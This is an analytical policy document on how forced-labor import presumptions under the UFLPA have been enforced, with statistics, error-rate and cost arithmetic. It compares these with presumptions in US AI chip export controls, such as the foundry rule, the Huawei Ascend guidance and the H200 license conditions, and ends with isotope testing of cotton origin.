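The table below combines figures that several people took from the dashboard at different times. The row for fiscal 2022, which for this law began on June 21, comes from JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* (2023). The counts for 2023 and 2024 are based on monthly averages of 334 and 383 stops in a letter to DHS from House Democrats led by DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025). It is unclear from the letter whether these are fiscal or calendar years, but fiscal years fit the cumulative totals better. The 2024 value is from a Reuters report by Groom (2026). The 2023 value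 is the $3.81 billion total for June 2022 to December 2025, reported in Miller's *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (2026), minus the values for the other periods. The number of releases in 2025 is the 6.5% release rate in Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) multiplied by that firm's total of about 7,325 stops. The last row comes from McAllister and colleagues. Pending cases are total stops minus releases and denials.

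| Fiscal year | Method | Stopped | Released | Denied | Pending | Value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from June 21) | Old | 1,530 | 622 | 196 | 712 | $470 million | $307,000 |
| 2023 | Old | about 4,000 | – | – | – | about $1.3 billion | about $325,000 |
| 2024 | Old | about 4,600 | – | – | – | $1.78 billion | about $387,000 |
| 2025 | Old | 7,423 | about 480 | 6,156 | about 790 | $191 million | $25,800 |
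| 2025 | New | 22,398 | – | 10,225 | – | $191 million | $8,500 |
| 2025 to April 2026 | Unclear | 17,651 | – | 10,959 | – | $295 million | $16,700 |

Santos and colleagues give 11,816 stops for fiscal 2024 and label the figure as the old method, but it does not fit other published totals. DHS's *In Just Two Years, Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force* (2024) put the total since June 2022 at just over 9,000 by July 2024, and Thompson Hine's *UFLPA Annual Strategy Update* (2025) put it at just over 16,700 a year later. If fiscal 2024 alone had 11,816 stops, the later total would have been well over 20,000. The 11,816 is probably a new-method count with the wrong label. If so, the average of about $144,000 that Santos and colleagues calculate from it is too low to compare with other years.

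The 17,651 in the last row also doesn't fit, because it covers 19 months but is smaller than the new-method count for the first 12. McAllister and colleagues do not explain their method. One guess is that they left out stops that never became detentions. Their dollar figure does fit, because subtracting the first 12 months leaves about $103 million for October 2025 to April 2026, and Miller reports $69 million of that by the end of December.

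Dollar values are therefore more reliable for tracking trends. They differ between sources too, but by less. The Volkov Law Group's *UFLPA Enforcement* cites Wall Street Journal figures of $1.58 billion for 2023, $1.40 billion for 2024 and $183 million for 2025, which are probably for calendar years.

Monthly counts are the least reliable. In early September 2025, the dashboard showed 14 stops for July. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called that number unprecedentedly low. DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi quote a press report that CBP changed the number to 184 after a reporter asked about it.

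### Why the value fell while the count rose

Even on the old method, CBP stopped about 60% more shipments in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, while their total value fell by almost 90%. The main reason is solar panels, which come in large consignments. Groom found that goods under the tariff code for semiconductor devices, which includes solar cells and panels, made up 82% of the value CBP had stopped since 2022. Mondaq's *US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) Release the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention* (2023) gives the average value of a stopped shipment as about $553,000 from Malaysia, a big supplier of panels, and $84,000 from China.

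By fiscal 2025 the typical stop involved much cheaper goods. On the new count, Santos and colleagues list 5,909 stops of drones, worth $8.9 million in all, or about $1,500 each. Clothing, footwear and textiles accounted for another 7,618, and the two groups together made up 60% of the year's stops. The semiconductor code had only 442 stops, but they averaged $267,000 and accounted for more than 61% of the value. Four stops of passenger cars were worth $7.3 million in total.

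It is harder to say why the solar stops declined. DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi suspect that CBP moved staff to work on the new tariffs. The number of stops did fall in spring 2025, from an average of 1,062 a month between November and March to just over 100 in both April and May. But their value had fallen before then. About 5,300 of the year's stops came in the five months to March, and even if they had accounted for the entire $191 million, they would have averaged only $36,000 each, less than a tenth of the 2024 average. Stops from October to December 2023 alone were worth $483 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Forced Labor Enforcement Statistics* (2024).

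Part of the explanation may be that importers had changed suppliers. CSIS cites a finding by Bernreuter Research, which follows the polysilicon market, that the top Chinese panel makers had set up separate production lines with non-Chinese polysilicon for the American market. The vinyl flooring industry also looked for other sources after CBP began detaining flooring in March 2023 on suspicion that it contained Xinjiang plastic, and imports dropped 48% year on year. If a presumption deters people, the number of stops should eventually fall, so a low number could mean that the law is working or that it is not being enforced. The spring 2025 collapse looks like a lack of enforcement, because supply chains do not change in a few weeks.

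Enforcement has since stayed at the lower level. McAllister and colleagues consider fiscal 2026 broadly in line with 2025. In August, Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) put the total since 2022 at nearly $4 billion.

### Releases, denials and errors

Any screen makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a lawful shipment that the screen stops or treats as unlawful, and a false negative is an unlawful shipment that it lets through. How often a stop is correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of unlawful shipments among all shipments before screening.

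CBP's error rate can't be read off its dashboard by counting every denial as correct and every release as a mistake, because the result depends heavily on whether shipments are counted by number or by value. Thompson Hine reports DHS totals showing that by August 1, 2025, CBP had stopped more than 16,700 shipments worth about $3.7 billion and denied over 10,000 of them, worth nearly $900 million. By this method, CBP would have been right 60% of the time by number and 24% by value. The rates differ because the average denied shipment was worth about $90,000, while the average of all the others was about $418,000.

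A release does not necessarily mean that CBP made a mistake. CBP may stop goods on suspicion, ask for papers, and release the goods if the papers are good, as the law intends. Some stops end before CBP asks for papers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Numbers See Monthly Drop*, the shipments CBP calls "targeted" include some that officers inspected but did not detain. A release also does not prove that the goods were lawful, since forged papers can fool CBP. Troutman Pepper Locke points out that the dashboard does not separate goods that CBP found to be outside the Act from goods whose importers rebutted the presumption.

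Congress has had trouble getting this information too. Axios' *Lawmakers call for more transparency on Xinjiang imports* (2023) reported that lawmakers had learned of nearly 300 shipments that CBP released after accepting the importer's claim. The importers had presumably claimed that the Act did not cover their goods, because an exception would have required a report to Congress. CBP had released about 1,300 shipments by early April 2023, so if both numbers are right, it released most of them for some other reason. In September 2026, members of both parties again asked DHS for figures on detained, released, excluded and seized goods, in a letter published by Rep. Chris Smith's office (2026).

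Release rates also depend on when they are calculated. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* (2023), CBP had released 1,608 shipments and denied 679 by the end of May 2023, so 70% of decided cases had ended in release. By about August, Ropes & Gray's *Updated Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Stats Released* reported 2,033 releases and 2,325 denials, which lowered the share to 47%. Cases that ended in denial evidently took longer to close, so a rate calculated early overstates how often shipments are released.

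Mirza (2026), in *The Impacts Of Forced Labor Prevention On U.S. Trade Policy*, puts the long-run release rate at about 50% of detained shipments before 2025 and about 35% with 2025 included. Certainty Software, which sells compliance tools, gives 5,783 releases and 10,274 denials by July 2025, which agrees with the lower figure. Even a 90% release rate would be weak evidence of how strictly CBP applies the clear and convincing standard, because that standard applies to exceptions, and importers appear to win release by showing that the Act does not cover their goods. Mirza therefore seems mistaken in taking the high rate as a hint that CBP may lack the staff to apply the standard consistently.

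A denial also does not prove forced labor. Thompson Hine (2023) explains that the dashboard counts goods as "denied" if CBP seized or excluded them or if the importer exported or destroyed them. Denials therefore include shipments that importers gave up on, whether or not forced labor was involved.

Importers often have good reason to abandon cheap goods rather than seek a review. The 6,156 shipments denied in fiscal 2025 were worth about $95 million, or $15,400 each. If an importer could sell such a shipment in another country for 70% of its American price, winning a review would be worth about $4,600. If the documents and legal work cost $5,000, the importer would lose money even if it won. On the average shipment stopped in fiscal 2024, the same 30% would be worth $116,000. Santos and colleagues also suspect that low values led importers to abandon goods rather than prepare a review, though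 they say the rise in denials might equally reflect stricter enforcement. The solar figures fit the first explanation, since Groom found that CBP had released more than 79% of the value stopped under the semiconductor code, about $2.5 billion.

An importer may also have lawful goods but be unable to prove it. VSUN, a Vietnam-based solar manufacturer, may be an example. In January 2026 CBP confirmed that it had detained VSUN panels. VSUN's Japanese parent, Abalance, said it "could not be confirmed" that there was enough evidence for an exception, but also said that neither company used raw materials from the Uyghur region (PV Tech, *VSUN solar modules detained under UFLPA*, 2026).

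The dashboard covers only the shipments that CBP stopped, so it leaves out any that CBP should have stopped but didn't. CSIS describes one group of such shipments that came to light by accident. After the task force listed a Chinese maker of car parts in December 2023, a German carmaker told CBP that cars on their way to American ports contained the Chinese company's parts, and got permission to replace them in port. Congress later reported that other carmakers with the same supplier appeared not to have come forward. Without the German company's report, CBP might have let all of these cars through.

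### What a stop costs the importer

There seems to be no published average for how long CBP holds goods. CSIS says that shipments can sit for months while the importer pays demurrage, the fee for leaving cargo at a terminal past the free period. If goods arrive at a steady rate, dividing the number of pending shipments by the number stopped each month gives a rough average wait in months. At the end of May 2023, 1,985 shipments were pending and CBP had been stopping about 380 a month, which gives a little over five months. By August the backlog was down to about 990, which gives between two and three months. The flow was not steady, and pending shipments are not always sitting in a warehouse, but both estimates fit CSIS's description.

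The best measured cost of a single detention is VSUN's. Abalance expected the detention to reduce its annual earnings by ¥3 billion to ¥5 billion ($18 million to $31 million). If CBP did not release the panels, the company planned to sell them in other countries for less. The loss is the company's own forecast. PV Tech does not give the shipment's value, so the loss cannot be calculated as a percentage of it.

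A stop can also cost far more than the goods are worth if a factory is waiting for them. In August 2025 CBP detained Korean-made solar cells bound for Qcells' panel plant in Georgia, and the plant had to slow production. PV Tech reports that the company announced a return to normal operations about seven months later, in March 2026. Groom mentions furloughed workers and delayed projects elsewhere in the solar industry.

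Importers also pay for paperwork, and nobody seems to have estimated that cost across a sample of them. Companies have to map their suppliers whether or not CBP ever stops their shipments, so the cost falls on far more importers than the dashboard covers. In a 2023 KPMG survey that CSIS cites, 69% of corporate respondents were checking their suppliers against the UFLPA Entity List.

Enforcement also costs the government money. Congress appropriated about $99 million to CBP for UFLPA work in fiscal 2022, when the presumption was in force for just over three months. That is about $65,000 for each shipment stopped that year, although much of the money went into systems that CBP still uses.

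### A screen for diverted chips

Suppose BIS screened 10,000 exports of AI servers, one server per shipment, and flagged 80% of the shipments that would be diverted and 20% of the lawful ones. Both rates are assumptions, and a real screen might do better or worse.

If 5% of the 10,000 shipments will be diverted, the screen flags 400 of the 500 diverted shipments and 1,900 of the 9,500 lawful ones, so only 17% of its flags are correct. If 40% will be diverted, the same screen flags 3,200 diverted and 1,200 lawful shipments, and 73% of its flags are correct.

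If *b* is the base rate of diversion, *s* the share of diverted shipments that the screen catches and *f* the share of lawful shipments it flags, the share of flags that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The table gives the results for four base rates, starting at about 3%, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the share of world AI compute that smugglers have diverted.

| Diverted share of all shipments | Diverted, flagged | Diverted, missed | Lawful, flagged | Share of flags that are right |
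|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 240 | 60 | 1,940 | 11% |
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 1,600 | 50% |
| 40% | 3,200 | 800 | 1,200 | 73% |

A flag from this screen is more likely right than wrong only if more than 20% of the shipments screened are headed for diversion. A rule that presumed diversion after every flag would therefore need a basic fact that limits it to sales where more than 20% are diverted.

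When most shipments are lawful, reducing false flags raises the share of correct flags much more than catching more diverted shipments does. If 5% of shipments are diverted, and a screen catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of lawful shipments, about 17% of its flags are correct. Catching every diverted shipment would raise that share only to 21%, while cutting false flags to 5% of lawful shipments would raise it to 46%.

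The UFLPA record cannot be used to estimate *b*, *s* or *f*, because CBP does not know what it missed. BIS could estimate the base rate for chips by checking a random sample. If it checked 400 randomly chosen exported servers and found that 20 had gone to a forbidden place or user, it would estimate a base rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. This would be much more informative than a count of seizures, but expensive, because the servers are spread across the world and their owners would have to cooperate.

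The seller of a flagged shipment can try to rebut the presumption. The circuit-board importer in the earlier example had about a 74% chance of assembling a complete file. If lawful chip sellers did equally well, about 500 of the 1,900 lawful shipments flagged at a 5% base rate would stay blocked. That would be more than the 400 diverted shipments flagged, even if no smuggler forged a convincing file.

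### The price of a 30-day hold

The cost of delay for AI servers depends mostly on rental prices. A 30-day delay to an eight-chip server removes 5,760 chip-hours of potential use. Suppose that each chip rents for $3 an hour, that customers would have used 80% of the hours, and that the server costs $400,000. These are round numbers for illustration, not market quotes. The owner then loses about $13,800 in rent, or 3.5% of the server's price, minus a few hundred dollars saved on electricity. Each $1 change in the hourly rate changes the loss by about $4,600.

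If the seller still owns the server during the hold, the seller bears the financing cost and any depreciation. Financing $400,000 at 10% a year costs about $3,300 for 30 days. If the machine's market price is also falling by 25% a year as newer chips arrive, the seller loses another $8,200. The total of $11,500 is close to the lost rent, but adding the two would double-count the loss, because rent pays for financing and depreciation.

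A hold under the UFLPA's rules could last longer, because an importer with two extensions has 120 days to answer. At the same rate, a 120-day hold would cost $55,000, or 14% of the server's price.

At a 5% base rate, 30-day holds on the 1,900 lawful servers would cost about $26 million, or some $66,000 for each diverted server flagged, which is a sixth of the server's value. At a 40% base rate, the cost per diverted server flagged would be about $5,000. On these numbers, the cost of delay alone would not rule out the approach, even if five out of six flagged servers were lawful.

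The larger cost comes from the 500 or so lawful sales that the seller cannot document. If each seller found another buyer at a 10% discount, the loss would be $20 million, nearly as much as the total cost of delay. If the sales fell through, sellers would lose $200 million in revenue. Drone and clothing importers seem to give up without seeking a review, but few of these sellers would. A $400,000 server is worth about as much as the average shipment CBP stopped in fiscal 2024, when solar dominated the totals, so sellers would have good reason to pay for a review. BIS would then have to read far more files for each shipment it stopped than CBP does for cheap goods.

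These sums assume that each server can be used without the others. But companies that train large models link many servers, and a missing part of the order can leave the rest idle. If a buyer ordered 128 servers and could not start work until the last ten arrived, a 30-day hold on those ten would cost up to $1.8 million at the same rental price, instead of $138,000.

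## Presumptions already written into chip export rules

US chip controls already contain a presumption much like the UFLPA's. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, BIS has presumed since January 2025 that any advanced logic chip leaving a foundry or packager is a controlled AI chip unless the company shipping it shows otherwise. The presumption is about what a chip is, not whether it will be diverted, but BIS wrote the rule after a very large diversion.

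### Sophgo and Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been under a strict US export ban since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. In a letter to BIS signed by its chairman, John Moolenaar, the House Select Committee on China (2026) said that Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, ordered about $500 million of wafers from TSMC as if the chips were its own products, then passed them to Huawei. The committee says Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei when the news broke.

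TSMC could lawfully make chips for a Chinese designer if the chips fell below the limits in 3A090, and it relied on the designer to describe them. A foundry could not easily check such a description, and BIS (2025) gave several reasons for this when it explained its new rule. The foundry's contract might forbid it to analyze the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from that file. Many foundries also never see the finished product, because the customer hires someone else to package the dies.

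Before 2025, BIS relied on a red flag, a warning sign that obliges the seller to inquire further. It required foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory mounted next to the die. A designer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have it packaged into something more powerful. BIS also concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceeded the 3A090 limits on their own.

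The committee's letter says TSMC faces a potential penalty of $1 billion. That is twice the value of the wafers, usually the most BIS can seek in a civil case. The penalty was still only a possibility in August 2026, almost two years after TechInsights found the die.

### The foundry presumption

If a logic chip was made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or has non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon, the rules presume that it falls under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the category, and was designed or marketed for data centers. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and lower numbers mean denser circuits.

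A foundry always knows which process it used, so the basic fact is not in dispute. Under the UFLPA's potential-input route, by contrast, the importer may have to disprove the basic fact as well. The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, not to distributors or server makers that resell the finished chip.

A foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized" by BIS's criteria;
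- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors;
- an approved OSAT packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no limit for 2028, when the 35 billion limit presumably still applies.

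BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla, and 24 approved OSATs. Other companies can apply, and an interagency committee weighs their record on export controls, their ownership and their ability to prevent diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join either list, because BIS thought they might come under pressure to give foundries false information.

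Overcoming the presumption takes less evidence than the UFLPA requires. An attestation from a company that BIS trusts is enough, whereas CBP is unlikely to accept affidavits. But the rule allows only a fixed set of ways to overcome the presumption. A foundry with strong proof that a chip belongs in a phone still cannot do so if the designer has no status with BIS and an unlisted company does the packaging. The foundry would have to apply for a license, which takes time and which BIS can refuse, but an importer who loses a UFLPA case has no similar fallback.

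### Authorized designers and the December 2026 deadline

Authorized status was meant to keep ordinary trade moving while BIS vetted designers. A designer qualifies if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, which include most US allies, and has no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its orders, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.

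That report includes a questionnaire about the designer, with questions including whether the company lacks a website, whether public records contradict its account of its business, and whether its senior managers overlap with those of a sanctioned company. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain counts as a red flag. The foundry is therefore partly responsible for vouching for the designer, even though the designer's status overcomes the presumption.

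Under the 2025 rule, a designer that met the criteria was authorized without having to apply, but only until April 13, 2026. Six days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. After the new deadline, a designer must also have applied for the approved list, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it applied. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official who now practices trade law, told S&P Global that the extension let designers from allied countries continue without worrying about the 180-day limit.

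A Japanese designer that applies on December 31 will therefore stay authorized until late June 2027. If BIS has not approved the designer by then, its chips will have to pass a transistor count or be shipped under a license. BIS expects the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

### Two dies and a package

Under the BIS rule, a die's transistor count is its area multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, so no one has to count them. If a process can fit 150 million transistors per square millimeter, a die of 120 square millimeters counts as having 18 billion transistors, and a die of 300 square millimeters as having 45 billion.

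Suppose also that the designer is a start-up in Chile, which is neither approved nor authorized. If TSMC makes the smaller die and packages it in Taiwan without adding other dies, it can overcome the presumption by attesting that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If TSMC sends the same die to a packager that is not on BIS's list, nobody whose word BIS accepts can attest to the finished package, so the presumption stands.

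The larger die exceeds the limit regardless of who packages it. TSMC cannot overcome the presumption by showing that the chip is for a games console, and under the 2025 rule it would need a license to send the chip anywhere in the world. Alternatively, the designer could apply for approved status.

If the start-up puts two of the smaller dies into one package, the total is 36 billion transistors, which is over the limit even though each die is under it. The rule counts the dies together to deal with customers who split a powerful chip into smaller ones. The package would still exceed the 2027 limit of 35 billion, but it would pass from 2029 if it had no HBM.

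### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all US chip industry revenue, asked BIS in March 2025 to exempt from the presumption chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which are unlikely to be used to train AI. The association anticipated BIS's concern that small dies can be combined later, and offered a narrower exemption for small chips that have neither HBM nor an equivalent such as a direct connection to another die. That seems a reasonable compromise, though someone would still have to confirm that the finished package has neither.

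The association also asked for an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Each customer typically gets a few hundred dies per batch, and the association suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer in each batch. Six hundred dies are very few compared with the millions that Huawei obtained, although a smuggler with enough shell companies could place many small orders. An exemption for a foundry's own test chips is even easier to justify, since they return to the foundry after packaging.

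The objection about timing is harder to answer. When the designer has no status and an OSAT does the packaging, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it ships the wafers, so the OSAT can attest only to the package that the customer plans. BIS defended its trust in packagers partly by arguing that a foundry doing its own packaging will "know definitively" what the final product contains. An OSAT attesting in advance does not know that. Its attestation is a forecast, which is close to what a chip exporter would have to offer under a presumption of diversion.

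The association also pointed out that a company that only tests chips cannot verify the transistor count, because the packager has that information. Some approved companies, such as Doosan Tesna in South Korea, mainly test chips. BIS could fix this by accepting attestations only from the company that packages the chip.

The association also asked to leave out "dummy" transistors, which only keep the surface of the die even during manufacture. This may not matter in the way it feared, because BIS's formula uses only area and density, so the number of dummies doesn't affect the result. But the formula counts a die with a lot of idle area as if it were full of working transistors, which makes some false positives certain.

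BIS accepted a rough measure because foundries and packagers can verify the facts behind it, such as the node and the transistor count, while performance figures come from the customer. It also expected the three routes to clear most lawful trade, because the countries whose designers can be authorized account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. BIS estimated that the rule would add only 375 license applications a year.

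Most chips at the 16/14-nanometer node or below are not AI chips, so the presumption alone would be wrong far more often than right. The ways to overcome it make it workable, because most of the chips come from a few hundred known designers and BIS can clear each designer once instead of clearing every shipment.

### Was the rule still in force?

The presumption that a chip falls under 3A090.a matters only if such chips need a license. According to a correction in the Federal Register (2025), the worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a chips comes from a paragraph in section 742.6 of the EAR. That requirement first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a foundry could have concluded that the license requirement no longer applied either.

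On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) decided that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule counted as a rule, because it suspended licensing and reporting duties for every company. GAO took Commerce's statement that the action would have a "significant positive impact" on the market as evidence that it was more than an internal matter. But the law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO agreed with Commerce that the plan to rescind the Diffusion Rule was not yet open to review, because Commerce had not begun the formal steps. Pillsbury noted at the time that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, although BIS still had a policy of not enforcing it.

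BIS evidently regarded the presumption as still in effect, since it otherwise had little reason to extend the designers' deadline in April 2026. The House Select Committee on China wrote in August that, to its knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout, but it worried that one of them might adopt the other reading or use it as a defense. It suggested that BIS either issue guidance confirming the worldwide requirement for foundries, or formally rescind the Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement elsewhere in the EAR. Moolenaar also asked for a briefing by August 31 on whether BIS had found any diversion caused by the confusion.

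The November 2026 rule rescinded the Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption in force, with amendments. BIS lists the worldwide license requirement among the provisions it removed, and its summary mentions no separate requirement for foundries. If there is none, a foundry that fails to overcome the presumption needs a license only when the chip's destination, the customer's ownership or the end use requires one. The foundry might then be able to ship the Chilean start-up's larger die to Chile without a license, even though the presumption still applies to it.

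The presumption became much harder to overcome for some designers. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean trade paper Electronic Times, 이 (2026) explains that the transistor-count routes are now closed if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in one of the five countries, such as Singapore, that the November rule added to the license requirement. This is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that order AI chips in pieces, each below the threshold, from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. For them, only the designer's own status can now overcome the presumption. Since authorized status is limited to Taiwan and the allied country groups, a Singaporean designer has to get BIS's approval. Until then, its foundry needs a license, even for a chip with 2 billion transistors that TSMC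 packages itself.

BIS has in effect made the presumption nearly conclusive for designers in those countries. It had begun treating the five added countries as high-risk places for finished AI chips only that month, and there seems to be no public estimate of how many of their chip designers are fronts.

### Who must prove what under the other rules

Several other chip rules move part of the burden to companies, though only some of them use a presumption.

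| Rule | What sets it off | What the company must show | What BIS must prove in an enforcement case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry presumption | Logic chip at 16/14 nanometers or below | A trusted designer, or a package under the transistor limit | A shipment without a required license |
| Headquarters rule | Ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | Nothing helps except a license | Where the parent is headquartered |
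| Affiliates rule | Buyer has an owner on the BIS Entity List | Listed owners hold less than half | The ownership share |
| Ascend guidance | Dealing in certain Huawei AI chips | BIS authorized the chip's production and supply | An earlier violation, and knowledge of it |
| H200 policy | License application for China or Macau | Supply, volume, security and test conditions | A breach of the license or a false statement |

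### Subsidiaries of Chinese companies

The same confusion affected the headquarters rule, which requires a license to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. According to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, the previous administration had made the rule part of the Diffusion Rule, along with the controls on foundry customers. Some sellers could therefore read the May 2025 announcement as lifting the headquarters rule.

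BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026, confirmed that the requirement applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses during an 18-month gap, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap. The 18-month figure looks too high, because less than 13 months passed between the two announcements. Even the time from the Diffusion Rule's publication in January 2025 to the guidance was only about 16 and a half months.

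The officials' answer matters for past sales. If the requirement never lapsed, a company that sold chips without a license to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company in December 2025 broke the law. Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to bring a case, so it could pursue this seller until December 2030. The seller would argue that it relied on a public statement from the regulator, which would be a fair point, at least when BIS set the penalty.

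Because the headquarters rule is not a rebuttable presumption, a seller cannot avoid it by proving that the subsidiary will keep the chips in Malaysia and never give its parent access. The rule simplifies BIS's case because BIS needs to prove only who owns the buyer, not what happened to the chips.

The affiliates rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. A seller who knows that its customer has an owner on the list, but cannot determine the size of the stake, has to get a license or drop the sale. In effect, the seller must prove that the stake is under 50%. BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, so sellers need to check whether BIS has extended it. The headquarters rule applies to AI chips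 whether or not the suspension continues.

Under the November 2026 rule on data centers, BIS must still prove the exporter's knowledge, but an operator that already supplies significant computing to Chinese-owned companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Cloud companies whose business was lawful until November now have to identify themselves and get permission to continue it.

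### Huawei's Ascend chips

On the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on advanced chips designed by Chinese companies, naming the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS presumed that these chips were made in breach of the EAR, because their makers had probably used American software, technology or equipment without a license. Anyone who buys, sells, finances, services or uses such a chip might therefore breach General Prohibition Ten. In its first press release, BIS went further and said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but it soon replaced this statement with a warning about the risks.

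To overcome the presumption, a company is supposed to confirm with its supplier that BIS authorized both the transfer of production technology to the chip's manufacturer and the transfer of finished chips from the manufacturer to the designer. Huawei and its suppliers hold the records, and BIS is unlikely to have licensed either transfer. In practice, the presumption works as a ban on these chips for any company that wants access to American technology. BIS made an exception for people who obtain the chips only to analyze them.

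The presumption is probably right for at least two of the three named chips. TechInsights found TSMC dies in the 910B and 910C, and if the committee's account of Sophgo is correct, those dies reached Huawei illegally. A particular chip might instead contain a die from a Chinese foundry, but BIS could then point to the American equipment that advanced foundries depend on.

The guidance is not a regulation, so BIS would presumably still have to prove a violation in a contested case. The guidance would help BIS more in proving knowledge, which General Prohibition Ten requires. A data center that buys Ascend chips after BIS has named them can hardly claim it was unaware of a possible violation. A presumption of diversion for Nvidia chips could not put buyers on notice in the same way, because a smuggled H100 is the same model as a lawful one.

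### Conditions for selling H200 chips to China

Nvidia's H200, an AI chip released in 2024, is well above the 3A090 limits. In January 2026, BIS moved chips of this class to case-by-case review, but only those with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants must also meet conditions set by BIS before it will consider a license for China or Macau.

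Some of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter has to certify that the chip is on sale in the United States, that supply there is sufficient, and that making chips for China will not take foundry capacity away from American orders. For each product, the total computing power it ships to China and Macau must not exceed half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. If Americans bought 400,000 H200s, Chinese buyers could get up to 200,000.

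Other conditions require an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and confirm their specifications. The buyer must also have security procedures and screen its own customers, so that unauthorized users cannot reach the chips remotely.

Here the applicant carries the whole burden from the start, because it is asking for permission and BIS can refuse. But the applicant can prove that it meets some conditions more easily than others. Nvidia can prove from its sales records how many chips it sold in each country, and a laboratory can measure a chip's speed. Nvidia can also show that a Chinese cloud company has procedures for screening its customers, but it cannot prove that the company will screen them properly two years after delivery.

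The EAR forbid false statements to BIS, so if an exporter certified that American orders would not be harmed and its records showed that they were, BIS could bring a case without tracing any chips into China.

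## Laboratory tests of where goods come from

The chip rules rely mostly on company certifications, and CBP's forced-labor reviews rely mostly on documents. For some goods, a laboratory can check the documents against the goods. This method is best developed for cotton. Testing a few threads from a shirt can show whether its cotton resembles cotton grown in Xinjiang, whatever origin the supplier wrote on the invoice.

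### How cotton takes on a local signature

Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in mass. About 1.1% of carbon is carbon-13, and nearly all the rest is the lighter carbon-12. Both are stable, meaning they do not decay. Evaporation, condensation and the chemistry inside a plant each slightly favor one isotope of an element over another, so the ratio of heavy to light atoms in a cotton fiber depends on conditions where the plant grew.

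*Differentiation of Cotton Fabrics Using Stable Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry* (Eckmann and Beussman, 2026) explains where three of these ratios come from. Oxygen and hydrogen ratios mostly follow the local water. Heavier water molecules condense first, so clouds that have already dropped much of their rain carry lighter water, and rain near a coast differs from rain far inland. Evaporation from soil and leaves removes lighter molecules, which makes the remaining water heavier. Carbon comes from carbon dioxide in the air, and its ratio changes as the gas diffuses into the leaf and enzymes act on it.

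Other elements add information about the soil. *Towards Verifying the Imported Soybeans of China* lists fertilizer, soil, industrial pollution and sea spray among the influences on nitrogen and sulfur ratios in crops. Plants also take up traces of metals such as strontium, in ratios that vary with the rock beneath the field. These ratios don't depend on the seed, so cotton grown in Xinjiang from Texan seed would have a Xinjiang signature.

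### From a thread to a match

To measure the ratios, a laboratory turns a sample into gas and passes the gas through an isotope ratio mass spectrometer, which separates molecules by mass. It reports each result as a delta value, the difference from an international standard in parts per thousand (‰):

δ = (*R*(sample) / *R*(standard) − 1) × 1,000

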